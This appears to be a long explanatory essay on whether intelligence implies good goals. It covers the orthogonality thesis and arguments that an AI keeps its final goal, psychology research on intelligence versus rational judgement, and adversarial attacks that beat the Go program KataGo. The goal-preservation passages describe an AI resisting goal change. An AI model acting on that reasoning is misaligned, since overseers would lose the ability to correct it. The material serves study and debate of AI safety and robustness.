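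### A goal judged by the goal one already has

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied that the standard argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He starts from Müller and Cannon's list of ways a generally intelligent agent might keep a terrible goal. The agent might be unable to reflect on its goals, or it might be able to but not do it. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but fail to act on the new ones.

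Häggström rules out the possibility that a superintelligence would be unable to reason well about ethics, because it exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest, including ethical reasoning. He also rules out the possibility that it would revise its goals but fail to act on them, because in the theory of AI a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. If its actions still serve the old goal, its goal has not changed.

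A superintelligence would think hard about its instrumental goals, since choosing them well is a large part of being intelligent, but Häggström leaves open how often it would examine its final goal. He thinks this may depend on the machine's design. People examine their final goals more than other animals do, but he calls it a wild extrapolation to infer that a superintelligence would do so even more.

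His main argument is that a system would judge any new goal by the goal it already has. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It has not yet changed its goal, so it compares the two by how many paperclips each would produce. A machine that cared about ecosystems would make fewer, so it keeps its current goal. It does so after reflecting on that goal, understanding the alternative and making no mistake in its reasoning.

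The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not look beyond paperclips and recognise a worthier goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier, then pursue that".

The machine can still change its goal if the change serves the old one. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its source code. The more powerful AI offers to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser starts to care about ecosystems, and threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it comes across if the maximiser refuses. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a response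 to another critic of fixed goals, makes the simpler claim that a system fixated on maximising a score would never choose an action that it expects to change how it scores outcomes. Häggström's example shows that "never" is too strong, though such cases are presumably rare.

Häggström then notes that the word "accessible" in the list of thoughts is ambiguous. It could mean that the machine can consider a thought, or that it can conclude the thought is true. A superintelligence can consider anything a person can, including the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. It will not accept that idea, and greater intelligence makes it less likely to, because the idea is false. So if the machine never concludes that killing all humans has negative utility, the reason might be that the claim is false for this machine. Its utility is the number of games it wins, and the claim holds everything else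 equal, including that number.

This works for the word "utility", which has a technical sense tied to an agent's goals, but it is less convincing for ordinary moral language. When people say that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, they do not mean that it wins more games of Go, and the machine would know that. A self-described moral realist gave a simpler answer in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, which is that the machine may accept the moral claim but not act on it.

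Another participant in that discussion tried to show what caring only about Go would be like from the inside. In this thought experiment, you are in a lifelike simulation where the people around you are unconscious puppets, and everyone you know is in a secret prison outside it. If White wins a certain game of Go, everyone goes free, and if Black wins, everyone is tortured forever. You would gladly bribe the puppet playing Black, and you would not worry about whether winning by superior play was more honourable. You could understand all fourteen thoughts perfectly well, but most of them would not affect what you did. A real Go maximiser would not need such false beliefs, because it would not care about people.

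Humans, however, do seem to change their deepest goals. Häggström suggests that this is because they have no clear view of what they ultimately want, if they have final goals at all, so they try out different lives and are easily influenced. A paperclip maximiser would not have this problem. But this explanation also limits his argument to machines that know exactly what their goal is and can predict what would happen if it changed. A machine as unclear about its goals as people are about theirs might revise them in a similarly haphazard way.

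### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) challenges the idea that a rational agent has to protect its goals. On this account, an agent is instrumentally irrational only when it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. Until the agent drops a goal, it is doing what the goal requires, and afterwards it no longer has the goal, so it never fails in this way. In a forum comment, *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, one of the three explains that keeping a goal is usually rational, but abandoning it is not irrational.

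A critic of the paper responded with a story about a woman called Marian, which he repeated in a LessWrong discussion also titled *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, and she decides not to press it. In Southan and colleagues' view, she is never irrational, because she paints on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is choosing something that will prevent it.

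The disagreement is about which goal an agent uses to judge the future. Suppose a machine wants paperclips and makes ten a day. Tomorrow it could switch to wanting cakes and make ten of those a day instead. Over two days, it would make 20 paperclips if it kept its goal, or 10 paperclips and 10 cakes if it switched. If it judges both days by the goal it has today, keeping that goal scores 20 and switching scores 10. If it instead judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, it scores 20 either way and has no reason to resist the change.

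Most people would probably say that a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible cares about tomorrow's paperclips now, and so judges the future by its present goal. A participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that a machine that instead maximised its score on whatever goal it held at the time would want to give itself an extremely easy goal immediately. The author who took part answered that the paper does not assume an agent that maximises anything in this way, and claims only that instrumental rationality does not forbid dropping a goal. He also found it plausible that real AI systems would keep their goals for other reasons, for instance because developers build agents whose preferences work roughly as human ones do.

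If Southan and colleagues are right, a superintelligence could abandon the goal of making paperclips without being irrational. That is not a reason to expect it to do so, and if it did, it might switch to making staples. Anyone who hopes that reflection will make machines kinder also has to explain why their goals would change in that direction.

### What moral realism would have to include

One possible reason a more intelligent system would revise its goals is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is correct, a future AI that is a genuine moral agent will align with objective values whether or not its designers want it to. The paper also observes that agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. The existence of a moral truth therefore does not by itself make anyone act on it.

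Häggström lists three further conditions that would have to hold: objective moral facts exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act accordingly. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds, but concedes that if it does, most of his argument about revising goals fails. He also admits that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal with any content, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

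Four thoughts that a Go-playing superintelligence might have show where each condition comes in:

| Thought | Would it accept the thought? | Would the thought change what it does? |
|---|---|---|
| "I cannot win if someone turns me off." | Yes | Yes, because it bears on winning |
| "Killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments." | Yes | No, because its goal does not mention them |
| "Killing everyone is objectively wrong." | Only if there are objective moral facts and it can discover them | Only if knowing such a fact is enough to motivate it |
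| "The moon is made of green cheese." | No | No |

People often believe that they should give more to charity and then give nothing, so the condition about motivation is substantial. Moral internalism is the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate those who make them. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung 2024) cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent internalism. If these opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither in the relevant sense.

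Dung argues that even the strongest version of internalism would not make a superintelligence safe. He considers the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well in theory but feels no inclination to act on it. Strong internalists allow that such people could exist, but say that an amoralist who calls killing wrong is using the words without fully meaning them, and so is not sincerely making a moral judgement. They would say the same of a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips.

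His argument exposes a difficulty with the Tall Order. If moral knowledge includes being motivated by it, then an agent that has this knowledge will act well, but a machine might be extremely intelligent and never acquire it. If moral knowledge is only the ability to give correct answers, intelligence is probably enough to acquire it, but the knowledge need not motivate the machine to act well. Anyone seeking reassurance would have to show that intelligence alone produces the kind of knowledge that motivates. Kant thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and more motivation to act on it, and Hume denied this, so the question has long been open.

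Müller and Cannon consider whether their opponents could save the standard argument by separating moral insight from moral motivation. They reply that this would be a new assumption that needs its own defence, and that the orthogonality thesis would then be unnecessary. Their first point is fair, but the second seems wrong, because a mind that knows what is right and pursues paperclips anyway is just the kind of mind that is possible under the thesis.

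They also suggest that their opponents could adopt relativism and deny that any goal is better than another, in which case human extinction would be a "risk" only from some points of view. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts moral realism himself, yet says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day. The moral realist on LessWrong is also a counterexample, since he thinks there are moral truths and still accepts the orthogonality thesis.

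Even a machine that followed objective morality might not spare us. Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. A machine acting on that principle would have reason to convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are unlikely to be the best design. He suggested a compromise in which the machine converts nearly the whole accessible universe but leaves the Milky Way for people and animals. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not endorse it.

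### Possible minds and likely minds

The orthogonality thesis has a weak and a strong version, and people often defend one and attack the other. The weak version, which is Bostrom's, is that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible. The strong version is that the methods people use to train AI are likely to produce one. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) accepts the weak version and gives separate arguments that training does lead to dangerous goals.

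Goal preservation supports the weak thesis. Häggström shows that a machine with the final goal of making paperclips could reason flawlessly and keep that goal, but he does not show how a machine would acquire it. Dung says in a plain summary of his paper that most of his case responds to objections to the thesis. His example there also starts from an existing goal. A football player who wants his team to win has a reason to keep wanting that, since he might otherwise join the other side.

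The main evidence in Müller and Cannon's paper is that people reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them. This is evidence about what intelligent minds tend to do, so it counts against the strong thesis but not the weak one. The evidence is also mixed. One participant in the LessWrong discussion listed Hitler, a Buddhist seeking Nirvana and a mathematician determined to prove Fermat's last theorem as generally intelligent people who kept to very different goals for years.

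The case for danger needs more than the weak thesis, which would be true even if the chance of such a machine were one in a trillion. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats orthogonality as the claim that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal, and lists it as one of the premises the case requires. Another is that a wide range of goals would lead an agent to seek power. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that even if intelligence places no limits on goals, the premise about seeking power depends on an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal.

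But the case does not need the strong thesis in full. A 5 per cent chance that training will produce a superintelligence with terrible goals would be alarming, even though that outcome would be unlikely. Häggström argues that the risk is real as long as we cannot be certain of the Tall Order, but this establishes only that the probability is above zero. He says he does not mean a tiny probability, and puts the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe within a hundred years at around 10 per cent, but he defends that estimate in a separate book.

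Dung draws some positive evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make highly rewarded actions more frequent. Engineers can choose almost any reward, as long as the system earns it often enough to learn from it. The same methods have produced programs that play a video game very well and programs that collect points by moving in circles forever. Dung takes the reward to determine the system's final goal, and takes intelligence to be the system's skill at earning reward, so goal and intelligence vary independently.

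The weak point in Dung's argument is the step from reward to goal. A system can learn a rule that merely coincided with the reward during training, as the smile detector did in Yudkowsky's example. Engineers may therefore have less control over a system's goals than he implies. Dung also leaves open whether just any reward could teach a system the very wide range of skills that a superintelligence needs. If only certain rewards can, the range of possible goals may be limited too.

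The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, has suggested a limit of this kind. Learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to ethically relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. If so, engineers could not easily remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging its general ability. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic, on the grounds that evolved intelligence involves values from the start because what an organism learns depends on what it needs. But this is also true of a parasite, so the values that come with intelligence need not be ones that people would welcome. Engineers also do not have to repeat the course of evolution.

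Language models provide more direct evidence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites their good moral understanding as a reason to doubt the argument from misalignment, though it accepts that goals may generalise wrongly to some degree in new environments. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests AI systems on ethical dilemmas from science fiction, goes further and presents its results as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, arguing that systems naturally acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence.

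The weak thesis allows a machine to know everything about ethics, so good answers to moral questions are not evidence against it. They are some evidence against the strong thesis if they also reflect how the systems act. Even then, intelligence may not be the cause, because developers train commercial language models to respond in ways that people approve of. That would fit the conclusion Fox and Shulman (2010) reached in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*. They examined three ways in which intelligence might lead to good behaviour: a machine might find it useful to treat people well, it might retain a benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each of these insufficient, or unlikely to happen unless designers worked to bring it about.

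Reflection might also narrow the range of goals without reducing it to one. Häggström, following a suggestion from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a machine's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals and asks where such paths can end. They can end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, and they all end at objective morality if the Tall Order holds. There might instead be several stable end points, and the one a machine reached would depend on its starting goal. A participant in the LessWrong discussion imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both grow steadily more intelligent. Each might give up many inconsistent opinions and still prefer his own country, because that preference came from his history rather than from an argument.

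## Whether cleverer people judge better

Psychologists have spent decades comparing people who differ in intelligence, though they can't make one person steadily more intelligent and watch how his opinions change. People are the best-studied case of high ability combined with uneven judgement, and the research gives a fair idea of which parts of judgement are closely related to ability and which hardly are.

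### Intelligence without rationality

The psychologist Keith Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia", modelled on "dyslexia". Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, traces it to his 1993 definition, "the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence". By intelligence he means what IQ tests measure. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, say that rational people act appropriately given their goals and beliefs, and hold beliefs that fit the available evidence. This definition of rationality is narrower than judgement in the full sense because it takes a person's goals as given, so an AI whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible could meet it.

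Stanovich gives two causes of dysrationalia in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*. One is that people are "cognitive misers", who use the least demanding way of thinking even when it is less accurate. In one puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80 per cent of people say it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Most people can work through both possibilities when told to, but few do so unprompted, and people with high IQs are only slightly more likely to.

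The other cause is missing knowledge, especially of probability and scientific method. In one problem, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it catches every case but also gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. People most often say that someone who tests positive has a 95 per cent chance of having the disease. The right answer is about 2 per cent, because among 1,000 people the test will flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are not. A clever person who has never learned to reason like this can easily get it wrong.

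### The dangerous car

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which many well-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. One problem described a car that was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. One group of American students read that the car was German and that the United States was considering banning it. A second group read that it was the Ford Explorer and that Germany was considering banning it.

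| | German car in the United States | Ford Explorer in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Would ban its sale | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Would keep it off the streets | 73.7% | 39.2% |

Psychologists call this tendency to favour one's own side myside bias. Students above the median for ability showed it just as strongly as those below. The problem is an imperfect test because it names only the American car, and some students may have known the Explorer as an ordinary family vehicle. But Stanovich's group found the same pattern in 15 opinions that went with people's own circumstances, such as smokers' doubts about the harm of second-hand smoke. The more able students were no less biased on any of them.

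Each student saw only one version of the car problem, so nothing in it suggested that nationality might be affecting the answer. Ability does help when the task contains such a warning. In one exercise, students are asked to assume that everything people smoke is good for them and that people smoke cigarettes, and to say whether it follows that cigarettes are good for them. It does follow. The instructions tell students to ignore what they know about the world, and more able students are better at doing so. Stanovich and West also found that more able people were less prone to several other errors, including denominator neglect, such as preferring 9 chances in 100 to 1 in 10 because 9 is bigger than 1.

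In an earlier paper, *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?*, Stanovich and West (1998) tested over 900 people on whether they considered how likely the evidence would be if a hypothesis were false (the false-alarm rate in the disease problem). Those who did scored higher on ability and were less swayed by their prior beliefs. So ability seems to help people make a correction once they see the need for it, but helps them much less to notice that need.

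### Other people's biases

Clever people are not necessarily better at recognising their own biases. Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described various biases to students, 482 of them in the first of two studies, and asked how prone they and other people were to each. The blind spot was somewhat larger in students who scored higher on tests of ability and reflective thinking. To check whether these students were in fact less biased, the researchers also gave participants problems that elicit the biases. Students with larger blind spots were generally no less biased.

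*The New Yorker* covered the study under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". A LessWrong commenter objected, in *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, that according to the study most biases weaken as ability rises, and the blind spot is an exception. The exception still matters, because people who underestimate their own bias see less reason to check their work.

### Numeracy and gun control

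A more alarming possibility is that clever people use their ability to defend what they already believe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults. Everyone took a test of numeracy, or skill with quantitative information, and then interpreted a small table of invented results. For some people the table was about a skin cream, and for others it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. A later paper, *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, uses this example of the gun version:

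| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities that had gun control, as shown in the last column, which participants did not see. At a glance, the figure of 223 suggests the opposite. The experimenters swapped the column headings for half the participants, so the correct answer favoured gun control for some and counted against it for others. The problem is hard, and Kahan (2017) reports that 59 per cent of participants got it wrong across all versions.

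More numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, Democrats and Republicans disagreed about what the numbers showed, and the most numerate disagreed most. Kahan attributes this to people protecting their standing with their own political group. A numerate opponent of gun control sees 223, likes what it seems to imply and stops there. A numerate supporter dislikes it, checks the numbers more carefully and finds the right answer. If the headings are swapped, the supporter stops at 223 and the opponent finds the right answer.

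Later studies have mostly failed to find this pattern. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) list one independent success, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. What counts as a success is not always clear. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (2024), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues say they reproduced the effect among 746 people but did not find more polarisation among the highly numerate, and Stagnaro and colleagues count that as a failure. In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, Ballarini and Sloman found that people favoured their own side but that numeracy did not make this worse. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, asked whether Ballarini and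 Sloman's study was a convincing replication.

Kahan and Peters had blamed such failures on small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, after one of the original team agreed that it was representative enough. They tested them on five political topics. People were about 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the gap was about 19 points among the less numerate and only 2 among the more numerate, although that difference could have been due to chance.

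This is better evidence than the original study, and it counts against the idea that cleverness makes people more partisan. Across all five topics, more numerate people got more answers right, but they favoured their own side about as much as everyone else did. This fits well with Stanovich and West's results.

### Where ability clearly helps

A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Stanovich puts the correlation between IQ and avoiding the cognitive miser's errors at 0.20 to 0.30, and between IQ and the knowledge that rational thinking requires at 0.25 to 0.35. These correlations are modest, but they come from separate tasks, each of which is a rough measure.

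Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published a much broader test, with 20 subtests, in their 2016 book *The Rationality Quotient*, according to an interview with Stanovich on Big Think. The overall score correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability. This is consistent with the smaller figures, because luck and quirks on single subtests largely cancel out in the total. If each of 20 subtests correlates at 0.3 with ability and 0.15 with every other subtest, their sum correlates with ability at 20 × 0.3 ÷ √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.15), or about 0.68. A person's ability therefore predicts how many mistakes she will make over a long series of problems much better than it predicts whether she will make a particular one.

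However, the overall score comes from testing individuals, so it will tend to miss the biases that people show when nothing alerts them. Researchers cannot score one person on the original car problem, for example, because the bias appears only when they compare groups who read different versions.

Ability also predicts success outside the laboratory. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at about 0.5. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that the usual statistical corrections had inflated such figures, and put the correlation at about 0.3. In 2015 Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported on a forecasting tournament in which volunteers estimated the chances of hundreds of world events. Those who scored higher on reasoning tests made more accurate forecasts, with a correlation of roughly 0.2. Political knowledge, open-mindedness,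 training and working in teams helped too.

If ability and the other measure both follow a bell curve, each of these correlations gives the chance that someone in the top half for ability is also in the top half on the other measure. With no correlation, that chance would be 50 per cent.

| Measure | Correlation with ability | Chance of being in the top half |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting accuracy | About 0.2 | 56% |
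| Avoiding the cognitive miser's errors | 0.20 to 0.30 | 56–60% |
| Knowledge needed for rational thinking | 0.25 to 0.35 | 58–61% |
| Job performance | 0.3 to 0.5 | 60–67% |
| Overall rationality score | About 0.7 | 75% |

Specific skills can matter separately from general ability. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* cites evidence that numerate people handle their money and health better, even when researchers control for intelligence. In *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, Baker, Patel and colleagues cite studies in which numerate people were less affected by how a question was worded. Stanovich and West found that this bias was unrelated to ability. Rationality also has consequences of its own. Burgoyne (2021) notes in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* that poor decision-making skills predict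 bankruptcy in adults.

Much of the evidence for a gap between intelligence and rationality comes from university students, whose abilities vary less than the general population's. This narrower range makes correlations with ability look smaller. If ability varied only 60 per cent as much among students as among everyone, a correlation of 0.30 in the student sample would correspond to about 0.46 in the population. But correcting for the range leaves a correlation of zero at zero, so the narrower range cannot account for the results on myside bias. Stagnaro and colleagues, who used a national sample, also found a partisan slant that barely changed with numeracy.

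### Wise reasoning

Most of these tasks have a right answer, unlike many of life's problems. The psychologist Igor Grossmann studies how people reason about conflicts, such as a family quarrel or a dispute between ethnic groups. Participants predict how the conflict will develop, and raters give them credit for admitting the limits of their knowledge, considering other points of view, expecting change and looking for compromise. In a 2013 study of about 240 American adults, he and his colleagues found that people who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives and had better relationships, even after allowing for verbal ability. They found no association between intelligence and well-being.

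The scoring depends on a particular view of wisdom, so someone who correctly sees that a compromise would be a disaster might lose marks for saying so. A 2014 study by Grossmann and Ethan Kross is less open to this objection because it compared how people reason about different problems. Participants reasoned more wisely about a partner's infidelity when it happened to a friend than when it happened to themselves. The gap disappeared when they thought about their own situation as an outsider would, so they had the ability to reason wisely but did not use it when they were personally involved.

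### What carries over to machines

The human evidence refutes the simple argument that any mind good enough at reasoning must also be free of elementary bias. Students who can follow an argument to an absurd conclusion when asked still favour their own country's car. A machine might likewise fail to use an ability it has where that ability is needed.

The numbers do not carry over to a superintelligence. They describe differences among people, who have similar brains and whose abilities vary little compared with the gap between them and such a system. A correlation of zero among students doesn't show that a bias would survive a thousandfold increase in ability, and the figure of 0.7 doesn't show that rationality would keep rising with ability. An informal survey that ranked people and machines together by coherence at least compares very different minds, though it relies on opinion.

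Kahan explained partisan reasoning by people's need to stay in good standing with their group, a need machines do not have. But language models learn from human writing and human approval, so they could pick up a similar slant anyway. Machines also do not tire, and their developers can have them consider every possibility each time, as people do in the Anne problem when told to. That should help with known errors, but somebody has to foresee an error to write the instruction for it.

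Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, which is why an employer can learn something about an applicant's general competence from an hour of puzzles. Machines may not show the same pattern, because developers train them on whatever data and tasks they have. An excellent score in mathematics may therefore be weaker evidence of common sense in a machine than in a person.

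## Superhuman skill beside elementary mistakes

The clearest case of a machine that far outclasses people but still makes mistakes a beginner could avoid comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Programs overtook the best human players about ten years ago. One of the strongest is KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019 and anyone can download.

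KataGo learned Go by playing an enormous number of games against itself. Its neural network takes a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations and runs the network on them. Researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program considers per move, and more visits make it play better.

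### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. It learned much as KataGo had, except that its opponent was a fixed copy of KataGo that did not learn from its losses. When searching ahead, the attacker could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random moves, so the researchers first matched it against early versions of KataGo. They moved it to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough, and finally gave the strongest version more and more search.

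A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker exploited this rule. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed as if they did not matter. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, KataGo lost the territory because of those stones, and so lost the game. This attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

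An attacker trained against this protected version found a more serious weakness. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits per move. The attacker beat it in 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games at that setting. The attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a very good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo.

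The attacker is nevertheless a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs because it has learned little except how to reach positions that KataGo misjudges. Human opponents don't misjudge these positions, so the attacker's strange opening moves put it at a disadvantage against them.

People can use the method without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot on a public server and 6 of 9 against Leela Zero, another superhuman program. Pelrine also beat the KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against several more programs.

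In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. He relied on strong play rather than the blind spot, had studied the program for months, and had a two-stone head start. Before the match he had said that nobody can currently beat AI in an even game, according to International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Pelrine, a much weaker player who knew the blind spot, could give KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win. He and Shin played different versions of KataGo, so the eleven-stone difference between their handicaps does not measure exactly how much the trick helps.

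### Three attempts at a repair

A novice can learn to defend against the ring from a short explanation. Tseng, McLean and colleagues therefore expected that a superhuman program could learn to do so too, and they tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

Wu had already been starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from ring positions since December 2022, at first 0.08 per cent and later a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but when the researchers trained it further against the updated KataGo, it began to win again with slightly different rings. Wu added examples of those rings too, but another retrained attacker still beat the May 2024 version in more than half of their games.

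One attacker found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. In what the researchers call the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but fewer when KataGo searched further.

For the second repair, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. By the end, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers but not the last one, which had used about a quarter as much computing power as the defence.

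For the third repair, the researchers trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that it might be learning a local test of whether a group is safe, which then fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, but the new program also lost to the ring. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates this program just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, so it is weaker evidence about superhuman play than the other two.

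| Defender | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with practice on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

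The first two repairs did help. The May 2024 version lost less often than the original did, even when the original used about 150 times as much search. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row stopped improving at a 4 per cent win rate, though it did win 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little effort, but they could not produce a program that withstood an attacker free to look for new ones.

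Wu explained why in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, and they come in a vast number of kinds, depending on the size of the ring, the empty space it encloses, whether the group inside can survive, and which groups are racing to capture each other. KataGo gets plenty of practice at ordinary capturing races, but too little of what it learns there carries over to rings. Each attacker stops searching after it finds one or two of the many weaknesses. The gift attack has a similar origin. The repetition rule makes no difference in well over 99 per cent of positions, and the network's predictions don't account for it in the rare positions where it decides the game.

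Practice also corrects the flaw in late positions before earlier ones. Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, wrote that a new network had improved mostly in positions a few moves before the capture. An attacker could still win by making the loss inevitable much earlier. A person who understands that a ring needs enough empty points around it can apply the idea to any ring at any stage, whereas KataGo's learning had to spread backwards from the final position over successive versions.

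KataGo has continued to improve, but nobody seems to have shown that the weakness has gone. In April 2025, KataGo's download page *Extra Networks* still described neural networks in general as weak at capturing races and very large groups. KataGo's developers released their own transformer networks in 2026, and in *Transformers are here* AI Sensei promises its customers fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That claim comes from a seller and concerns ordinary games, where the ring went unexploited for years, so only a newly trained attacker would be a fair test.

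### What the Go results imply for other systems

KataGo shows that greater capability does not always remove blind spots of this kind. On average it plays far better than any human, but it makes a blunder that an amateur would not, while estimating its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that some people had assumed such blind spots would disappear once a system became capable enough.

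This result does not show that every capable system has a flaw this gross. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo cannot read a warning about rings or notice that it has lost its last ten games in the same way, while a system with general intelligence might do both. The attacker could also play repeatedly against a fixed version of KataGo, which had no memory of earlier games, until it found a mistake it could exploit every time. No one has ever been able to do this to a human champion, and such an experiment might reveal some embarrassing weaknesses in human play too.

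Tseng and colleagues are more pessimistic. They regard Go as an easy place to build a robust system, because the rules are exact, an attacker can only place stones or pass, and the programs are far better than humans. If training cannot remove a known flaw there, they expect robustness to be harder to achieve in open-ended tasks. This seems right for systems that learn as KataGo does and then stay fixed, but it applies less to a system that can reason about its own defeats while it is still playing.

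Every Go program must misjudge some positions, because the game has around 10<sup>172</sup> of them and perfect play is out of reach. But we can't infer from this whether the errors will be subtle or elementary, or whether an opponent could find them with little effort. A superintelligence would likewise misjudge some situations in the real world, and we can't infer from that how basic its errors would be or how easily others could find them.

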